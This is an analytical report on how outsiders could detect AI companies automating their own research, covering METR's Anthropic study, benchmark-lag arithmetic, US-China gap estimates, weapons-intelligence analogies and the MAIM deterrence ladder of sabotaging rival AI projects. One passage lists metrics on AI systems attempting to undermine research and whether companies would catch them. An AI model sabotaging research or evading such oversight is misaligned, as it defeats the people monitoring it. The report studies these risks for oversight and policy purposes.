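The company's progress also depends on its computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Kwa borrows a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, eight times as much code, which corresponds to 2.83 times the research output, makes progress about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace would require about 3.5 times the output.

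The formula assumes that code can replace other kinds of research work to a moderate degree, but Kwa shows that this assumption matters little. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive for them to produce eight times as much code. That would have freed much of their time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they will have spent more time coding, so AI only had to make each hour of coding about five times as productive. The two effects nearly cancel, and the estimated multiplier on researchers' output stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions.

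Counting lines of code is a bigger problem, because AI may write more of them to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task with access to AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If that also holds at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the same two formulas give a speedup of about 1.5. But Kwa's main estimate assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the speedup would be about 1.9. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, so these figures are best read as an illustration of how a large rise in output can produce a much smaller rise in pace.

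### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the shares on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them.

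Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures measure how much Anthropic uses Claude, though, and the effect on the pace of research could be modest. If the tasks Claude now leads used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now take none, progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if many of the tasks it leads are ones nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

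In April, Anthropic described its progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, in a passage that Kwa quotes. In September it again reported no sustained doubling.

OpenAI published its own measurements the same month. It said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own, up from less than one before June. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

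eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, which is different from how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they had much more computing power to run them with. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up by less than these measures suggest.

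An internal study that Anthropic released in October indicates where some of the gain is lost. By August, its employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees were. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Setting up and supervising AI accounted for 10 percent of these sessions in the autumn of 2025 and 22 percent by the following spring. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week in some teams. Human attention seems to have become one of the slow parts of the project that faster coding can't shorten.

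### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace appeared in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR worked inside Anthropic with access to staff, results from unreleased models, and information about training and computing capacity. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the pace was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia's English summary of the study adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

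METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

This is compatible with Anthropic's statement of a month or two earlier, although the two appear to conflict. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling. Kwa's calculation for the spring gave almost the same number, though with margins this wide, the close match is partly luck. The internal speedup may be somewhat higher than 1.7, because Anthropic was already getting some help from AI in the period METR used for comparison.

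METR noted that the benchmark index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also cannot check the main findings, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR told readers they would have to trust its judgment more than usual.

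### Why people inside a company are unsure too

Employees' own estimates vary far more than METR's. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests. In a survey the next month, the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI. By October, some said in informal Slack polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

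If METR is even roughly right about the company's pace, none of these reports can measure it. They may still be honest accounts of how fast particular tasks go, but there is good evidence that people misjudge that too.

METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the easier tasks, which would have made it look more useful than it is.

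Before they began, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when they could use it, but they thought it had taken about 80.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about an AI company in late 2026, because the tools have improved a great deal and these developers knew their own projects so well that they had less to gain from help. But they had done the work themselves, task by task, and still got the direction of the effect wrong. A manager who asks researchers how much AI speeds them up may get an answer that is wrong in the same way.

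METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks for both groups:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the original trial | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

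Either result could be due to chance. METR also thinks both probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took.

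*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data to look for larger effects. It found a speedup of 6 percent across all tasks, 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. These gains are still small, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

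The best way to tell real speedups from imagined ones is a trial in which some people work without AI, and such trials have become harder to run as AI has become more useful. They would be harder still for AI companies, because some of their most expensive employees would have to work without their main tool while competitors kept going.

### What public sources can reveal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that showing this requires direct evidence from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" and is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research.

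Companies also have reasons to slant what they release. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company might also overstate its automation to impress customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR's study came out.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, and an outsider can estimate a few of them without the company's help. They recommend starting with the number of researchers and the use of computing power. The table compares what outsiders can learn with what only the company knows, for the metrics that bear most on speedup:

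| Metric | What outsiders can use | What needs the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at AI research tasks | Tests of released models | Scores of unreleased models |
| Computing power needed to reach a given score | Published results and new tests | The efficiency of unreleased methods |
| Number and seniority of researchers | LinkedIn and other public sources | Individual performance |
| Use of computing power | Estimates based on spending | The split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers |
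| Computing's share of research spending | Rough estimates at best | The accounts |
| How researchers spend their time | Almost nothing | Time-tracking data |
| AI's part in major decisions | Almost nothing | Staff surveys and approval records |
| What AI may do without approval | Almost nothing | Lists of permissions |

Outsiders can also run trials with released models, as METR did, and test those models for signs of misbehavior. The remaining metrics require access to the company. One is a survey of staff about their productivity. The others concern errors in AI-written work, attempts by AI systems to undermine research, and whether the company would catch them. These last metrics matter more for judging whether people still control the research than how fast it goes.

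Outsiders can easily misread even the metrics they can estimate, such as headcount. At Anthropic, technical teams kept growing while the use of agents soared, so an outsider who expected automation to reduce the number of researchers would have seen no sign of it.

Junior staff fell from 27 percent of Anthropic's technical hires in January 2025 to 9 percent in June 2026, and an outsider who tracked seniority might have noticed. But the company was also growing fast and reorganizing, and it does not claim in its own study that AI was the only cause. Chan and colleagues had anticipated that staffing would be hard to interpret, because until AI can do every part of the work, each researcher may become more valuable and a company may want more of them.

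Computing power is easier to observe because data centers are large and use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses satellite images and building permits to follow their construction, power use and capacity. But the clearest sign of automated research would be a company shifting computing power from serving customers to running its own agents, which it can do without any change visible from outside. Estimates based on spending also miss such details. In 2024, many leading developers also stopped disclosing how much computing power they used to train their models.

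An outsider can also look at work that a rival has made public. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, its coding agent, along with a record of who changed what and when. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change. By their estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours.

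This evidence comes from inside a rival company and was gathered without its cooperation. However, it covers one product that OpenAI chose to make public, and the engineers working on it may use AI differently from the researchers who train new models. It also measures output, so an outsider would still have to make a conversion like Kwa's, which relies on uncertain assumptions.

### What a speedup would look like in released models

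The remaining approach is to watch how quickly a rival's released models improve. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, since April 2024.

Suppose a rival's models improve at that rate, and the rival releases each one three months after finishing it. Its pace then doubles for six months. In the table, zero is the score of its best internal model on the day the speedup begins:

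| Months since the speedup began | Best internal model, no speedup | Best internal model, pace doubled | Best public model, no speedup | Best public model, pace doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.75 | −3.75 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 15 | 3.75 | 7.5 |

After three months, outsiders can't see any difference, because the rival finished its newest public model before the speedup began. After six months, the rival has gained 15 points internally, while its best public model stands at 7.5. Without a speedup, that public model would have stood at 3.75, so the only visible sign of the doubled pace is a difference of 3.75 points.

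An extra 3.75 points is about the size of an ordinary step from one record-holding model to the next. In November 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, three points above the previous record. Releases are also irregular, and developers sometimes train a much larger model than before. A single model could easily score 3.75 points higher than expected without any speedup in research.

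An outsider also can't interpret the scores without knowing how long the rival holds its models back, because a change in that delay can look like a speedup or hide one. If the rival had no speedup but began releasing its models immediately, its best public model would also reach 7.5 points after six months. If its pace doubled but it lengthened the delay from three months to four and a half, its best public model would reach only 3.75 points, the same as if neither had changed.

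More generally, if *s* is the speedup, *t* is the number of months since it began and *L* is the release delay in months, the extra points visible to outsiders are 1.25 × (*s* − 1) × (*t* − *L*), once *t* is greater than *L*. With a three-month delay, a speedup of 1.7, roughly what METR's figures imply for Anthropic, would add only about 2.6 visible points after six months. After a year it would add nearly 8, which is much harder to dismiss as an ordinary step. Patient outsiders would probably notice a lasting speedup eventually, but many months late, and they still could not tell from the scores whether AI had caused it.

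The gap between internal and public models also widens during a speedup, even if the release delay stays the same. In the example, the gap grows from 3.75 to 7.5 points. That is six months of progress at the old pace, although the rival still holds each model back for only three months.

Outsiders got a rare look at this gap in April 2026, when Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. R&D World reported that, in Anthropic's data, the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks and was about level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the other, a test of knowledge in many languages. METR tested an early version but could establish only that it could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

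Outsiders could learn a good deal about the model's capability from these results. But they had only Anthropic's word for its effect on the pace of research, which the company had described that same month as "well short of" a doubling. If Anthropic had published nothing, outsiders would have had to judge it by public models such as Claude Opus 4.6. That model scored 53 on a different index, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, four points behind the best models from Google and OpenAI. Outsiders could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was trailing both companies.

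## How accurate have outside judgments of rival AI developers been so far?

The best-known test of outside judgment in AI came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, a preview of o1, only four months earlier.

R1 was also open-weight, so outsiders could download the trained model and quickly check how good it was. DeepSeek reported results for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* suggests that o1 was probably slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish results that flatter them. People disagreed much more about how surprising R1 was, and why.

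### OpenAI's forecast

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, spoke at a Washington conference in June 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), she said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior American officials that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek's model appeared about five months later. Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to catch up first.

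On this account, OpenAI correctly predicted how long its lead would last but was wrong about who would end it. An official who believed the forecast might have spent those months watching Google and Anthropic instead.

The forecast looks less precise because it's unclear what "ahead" meant. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in early December. R1 performed about as well as the full version, so the gap between public releases was four months counting from the preview, or less than seven weeks counting from the full version. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, in December, so R1 had not caught up with OpenAI's newest work. The story also depends on the memory of one employee, and it makes that employee's company look fairly good.

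### Did American intelligence give a warning?

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the intelligence agencies had not warned policymakers about DeepSeek's achievements. Its evidence is that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This is weak evidence, because officials can also be surprised by something they were warned about but ignored. The article concedes that much of the agencies' work is classified, and it mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

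AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar claim, that R1 shocked "possibly even the US intelligence community", but it relies on The Cipher Brief and adds no evidence. Historians can read what analysts wrote about the Soviet bomb, but until the intelligence agencies release their reports on DeepSeek, nobody outside can say whether they underestimated it.

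There is better evidence that outsiders could have anticipated DeepSeek's rise. Chinese media had run glowing profiles of the company since 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. In November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview of R1. A month later it released V3, the model it built R1 from. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic noticed it at the time.

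So specialists were less surprised than investors and politicians. But these signs are much easier to spot now than in 2024, when DeepSeek was one of many Chinese companies building AI models.

### The six-million-dollar model

A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17 percent of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Many people had read that DeepSeek had done for about $6 million what cost American companies billions. If that were true, the world might need far fewer chips.

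The $6 million figure was probably accurate, but it covered much less than many readers thought. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens (pieces of text). For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI found these numbers plausible and estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost roughly another $1 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas and got a similar result for V3, about 2.5 million chip-hours.

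DeepSeek's $6 million figure excludes staff and the experiments the company ran to learn how to train the model. Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which he values at about $1 billion. He also says that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That is the fair figure to compare with DeepSeek's $6 million, since both cover training a single model.

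Amodei goes further and argues that V3 was no cheaper than ordinary progress would predict. He guesses that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold each year. American companies had developed comparable models roughly a year earlier, and he thinks V3's lower quality accounts for another factor of two. On that reasoning, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Eight times $6 million is $48 million, which fits his description of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. But both factors are his rough estimates, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek.

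A later statistical study also found no clear sign that DeepSeek was unusually efficient. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of computing power from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times as much computing power raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789. Being a DeepSeek model rather than one from a small developer raised them by 0.282, which is equivalent to having 10^(0.282/0.789), or about 2.3, times as much computing power.

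That estimate is so uncertain that there may be no advantage at all. Microsoft's equivalent figure was about 60. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to computing power. But they left out reasoning models such as R1, and an average across all of DeepSeek's models could hide one that was unusually efficient.

DeepSeek made real technical advances. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing power to train as DeepSeek's V3 and scored significantly lower. But Epoch AI judged in early 2025 that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American companies in efficiency.

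Prices misled people too. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thinks most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin. An outsider who treated prices as costs would have greatly overestimated R1's efficiency.

DeepSeek may also have learned from its rivals' models. Nine days after R1 came out, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had improperly used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers more generally of doing this aggressively, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If a company can copy some of its rival's progress, a short gap doesn't show that the company could move as fast on its own.

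### Overestimates of Chinese AI

The reaction to R1 is the clearest case of Western observers overestimating a Chinese developer. DeepSeek had mostly kept pace with falling costs, but they believed it had fundamentally changed the economics of AI. A year later, a commentary on Tufts University's website noted that Nvidia's shares had risen far above their earlier level.

Other examples are scattered remarks that no one has scored as forecasts. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, said in November 2017 that China might roughly match the American level in five years. Five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies hurried to produce something similar. In May 2024, Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years, but by December he said that China had caught up remarkably in six months. He may have overestimated China's progress in 2017 and underestimated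 it in May 2024.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which surprised Silicon Valley and ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. That month one technology executive told NDTV, in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, that "soon there won't be a gap at all". By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, because American companies had released better models. The executive gave no date, so his forecast can't be called wrong, but the gap did not keep shrinking that autumn.

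Outsiders can also overestimate Chinese companies by relying on the companies' own test results. In April 2026 DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two recent American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests, including some non-public ones, and found V4 Pro closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was weaker in abstract reasoning, software development and cybersecurity.

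### The gap in 2026

Testers usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They find an older American model that a new Chinese one matches, then count the time between the two releases. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek about eight months behind because its V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

The table compares this figure with three others, from the security company Recorded Future (2025), NDTV, and the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

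| Who made the estimate | When | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | Leading Chinese and American models, on public rankings | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open-weight Chinese models and leading closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
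| Epoch AI | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates agree fairly well on the size of the gap but less on whether it is growing. CAISI thought it was widening. The British institute thought it had narrowed from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. The Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likewise found a roughly constant lag.

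The choice of tasks probably explains some of this, since a model can be nearly level in mathematics and far behind in something else. The timing of the measurement also matters. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every four months, and each one matches the best American model of five months before. The measured lag will be five months on release day and almost nine just before the next release, even though neither company has changed pace.

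Some comparisons also measure the gap in performance rather than time. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence said that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. That figure doesn't show how long the Chinese companies would need to catch up.

Several groups that publish estimates have an interest in the answer. The Decoder suggests that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, wrote in *2028* (2026) that American systems were "at least several months ahead" but called such estimates "necessarily uncertain". Even so, groups with different interests have arrived at similar figures, so any one group's bias is less likely to explain them.

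### What the record can't settle

All of these measurements compare released models. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, points out that China runs unreleased models. American companies hold models back too, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so the real gap may be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

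A change in the public gap is also weak evidence about its cause. Tom's Hardware reported in the autumn of 2026 that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, mainly because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries and American developers had become better at preventing distillation. Artificial Analysis had also changed how it calculated its index, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' relative scores.

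A speedup in American research would also widen the gap, and an outsider who saw only the gap widen could not tell such a speedup from a shortage of chips in China. In April, Epoch AI described leading companies' gains from using AI in their own research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected them to matter more within a few years.

The record so far supports only modest conclusions. Outsiders can usually estimate how far a released model is ahead of or behind its rivals to within a few months. They have been less reliable at predicting which company would catch up and at estimating what it had spent. OpenAI forecast when a rival would match a particular capability. That was the only forecast with a clear time range, and Mulligan disclosed it only after the outcome was known.

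There is no confirmed case of an AI developer secretly speeding up its research. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest, but Anthropic had invited METR in and was already publishing figures on its use of AI. Nobody can yet calculate how often outsiders would miss a hidden speedup, or how often they would suspect one that wasn't there.

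## Which lessons from the weapons cases apply to AI, and what would each error cost there?

No hidden AI speedup has been confirmed, so outsiders have no mistakes of their own to learn from. The errors that misled analysts about Soviet and Iraqi weapons have close parallels in AI, but some of the lessons apply more strongly to AI than to weapons, and others less.

### Do chips limit a rival as uranium was supposed to?

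In 1947 American analysts trusted a low estimate of Soviet uranium reserves and used it to dismiss good evidence that the Soviet program was further along. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, because governments can try to limit who gets a dangerous technology by controlling either one. Analysts could make the same mistake with chips. If they believe that American export controls have kept a Chinese developer short of chips, they may dismiss signs that its research has sped up.

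A shortage of chips should be stronger evidence against a rival having a large AI speedup than the supposed shortage of uranium was against a Soviet bomb. A first bomb needed only a small part of the Soviet uranium supply. A company that uses AI to do research needs computing power all the time, both to run the AI systems and to carry out the experiments they design.

Knowing how many chips a company has does not reveal how it uses them. If the company raises the share of its chips it uses for research from 10 percent to 50 percent, it has five times as much computing power for research without buying more chips.

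Better methods also get more out of each chip. If the cost of training a model to a given standard falls fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, a company with a quarter of its rival's computing power can match the rival's current model a year later. The chip count itself may be too low, because companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. In 1948 American analysts assumed, without much evidence, that their export controls were holding the Soviets back, and analysts today could easily do the same.

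Estimating a rival's chips is still worthwhile, provided the estimate is given as a range. If other evidence suggests that research is moving faster than the chips should allow, analysts should recheck the chip estimate before they reject the evidence.

### Methods that nobody is looking for

Before 1991, analysts followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases and overlooked its calutrons. In AI, outsiders mostly follow data centers and large training runs. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that progress could come instead from new algorithms, new model designs or ways of learning from less data. He imagines American spy agencies failing to notice that a Chinese developer has adopted a powerful new design.

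Such a miss would be easier to make than the one in Iraq. The calutron plant at Tarmiya showed up in photographs, though the Americans misjudged its purpose. But a few researchers could develop a better training method on chips their company already owns, so there would be nothing new to photograph.

Arnold's main example, DeepSeek's R1, supports him less than he thinks, because Epoch AI judged DeepSeek's methods to be about six months behind those of leading American companies. Large surprises from new methods may also be rare. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doesn't expect a sudden jump, because AI has improved fairly steadily so far.

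Delaney also describes a possible miss by China. Many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. If they are wrong, an American developer could surprise China with a method that everyone knew about. This would resemble the calutron error more closely than Arnold's example does, because specialists knew about calutrons and had dismissed them as impractical.

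Analysts could guard against both errors by listing the ways a rival might speed up, including unpromising ones, and asking what traces each would leave. For example, a rival with better algorithms might release models that perform unusually well for the computing power they use.

### Chip purchases and aluminum tubes

American analysts took Iraq's aluminum tubes as a sign of a nuclear program, although they matched the tubes used in an Iraqi rocket. Arnold gives a similar example of a false positive in AI, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that Chinese AI is surging ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service.

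Buying chips is even weaker evidence of a secret program than buying the tubes was. Analysts could measure the tubes and compare them with those used in rockets and centrifuges. Inspecting chips would not reveal their purpose, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon.

Ordinary companies are also buying chips in huge numbers. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has a large speedup. A developer with a speedup would buy many more chips 90 percent of the time, and one without a speedup would do so 80 percent of the time. Seeing the purchase should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 22 percent.

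A sudden shift of chips from serving customers to research would be much better evidence, but outsiders can rarely see it. They may also mistake an increase in their own monitoring for an increase in activity, as analysts may have done with the trucks at Iraqi depots in 2002. More people now track data centers, so some of the apparent growth may come from places nobody checked before.

### When is silence a sign of concealment?

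When analysts found no evidence of Iraqi weapons, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. An AI company that stops publishing its research could attract the same suspicion.

Sometimes that suspicion is correct. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how American physicists began to conceal their fission results once a bomb looked achievable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors and was indeed building nuclear weapons. It assembled its first in 1979 and five more by 1990.

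Flerov's inference was strong because physicists normally published such work and had little other reason to stop. AI companies have a commercial reason to keep their methods from competitors, whether or not AI is speeding up their research. Many already keep their use of computing power secret, so another company doing the same reveals very little. Silence would be more informative if a company regularly published measurements of its own speedup and then stopped while its competitors continued.

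### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI speedup is a rate, so no single event like the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 would reveal it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI's help to researchers will increase smoothly. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could estimate the company's pace only within a wide range. Analysts who misjudge a rival's speedup may never find out, so they will have little chance to improve.

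An AI company's own statements are also harder to interpret. Iraq had an obvious reason to deny having weapons, although Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles show that governments exaggerate too. An AI company may want to impress investors and avoid alarming regulators at the same time, so an outsider can't assume that it always overstates or always understates its progress.

Finally, information about AI goes out of date sooner. If a rival were moving at ten times its old pace, a three-month-old report would miss as much progress as the rival used to make in two and a half years. The Americans took about four years after Sputnik to correct their overestimate of Soviet missiles, and the correction was still useful when it came. After a similar delay, a corrected estimate of a fast-moving AI project could be worthless.

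Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They think two governments could look at the same systems and each expect to win a war.

### What could a rival company lose?

A company that wrongly believes a competitor has sped up may shorten its safety tests or release a model early, taking on risk to close a gap that doesn't exist. If it instead misses a real speedup, the competitor may overtake it and win its customers.

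Being overtaken is often temporary, as the quick rise and fall of Kimi K3 in the rankings suggests. Being overtaken would be more serious if the first company to automate its research could keep increasing its lead.

The company bears only part of the harm from a dangerous release, so it may react to weaker evidence than everyone else would want. Suppose the company would lose 10 if it were overtaken. Cutting its safety tests would prevent this, but would create an expected loss of 2 for the company and 6 for other people. By the threshold rule, the company should cut the tests if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the competitor has sped up. If the harm to other people counts too, it should cut them only above 80 percent.

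How a laggard reacts also depends on its relations with the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the model also shows that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high and less dangerous when it is low. If companies behave similarly, exaggerating a competitor's lead does the most harm between very hostile rivals.

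### Sabotage between states

A government has more drastic options than a company. If it overestimates a rival's progress, it may sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. If it underestimates that progress, it may act too late to stop the rival from gaining a decisive advantage or losing control of a dangerous system.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his coauthors think governments will sabotage rivals' AI projects rather than wait. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens every other state. If it succeeds, it could dominate them, and if it loses control of the system, they could all be destroyed. They expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that foresees this has less reason to start.

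Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

- spying on a developer's internal messages, devices and buildings
- secretly spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often
- openly attacking data centers or their power plants with computer code
- bombing them
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research and development needed to build their successors. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. In their example, a developer builds an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and makes 10,000 copies of it. If this sped up overall progress even tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year.

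MAIM depends on preemption, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM, a government would instead act on an estimate of what a rival is about to achieve, so a mistaken estimate could lead directly to an attack.

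### Can governments see enough to make the threat work?

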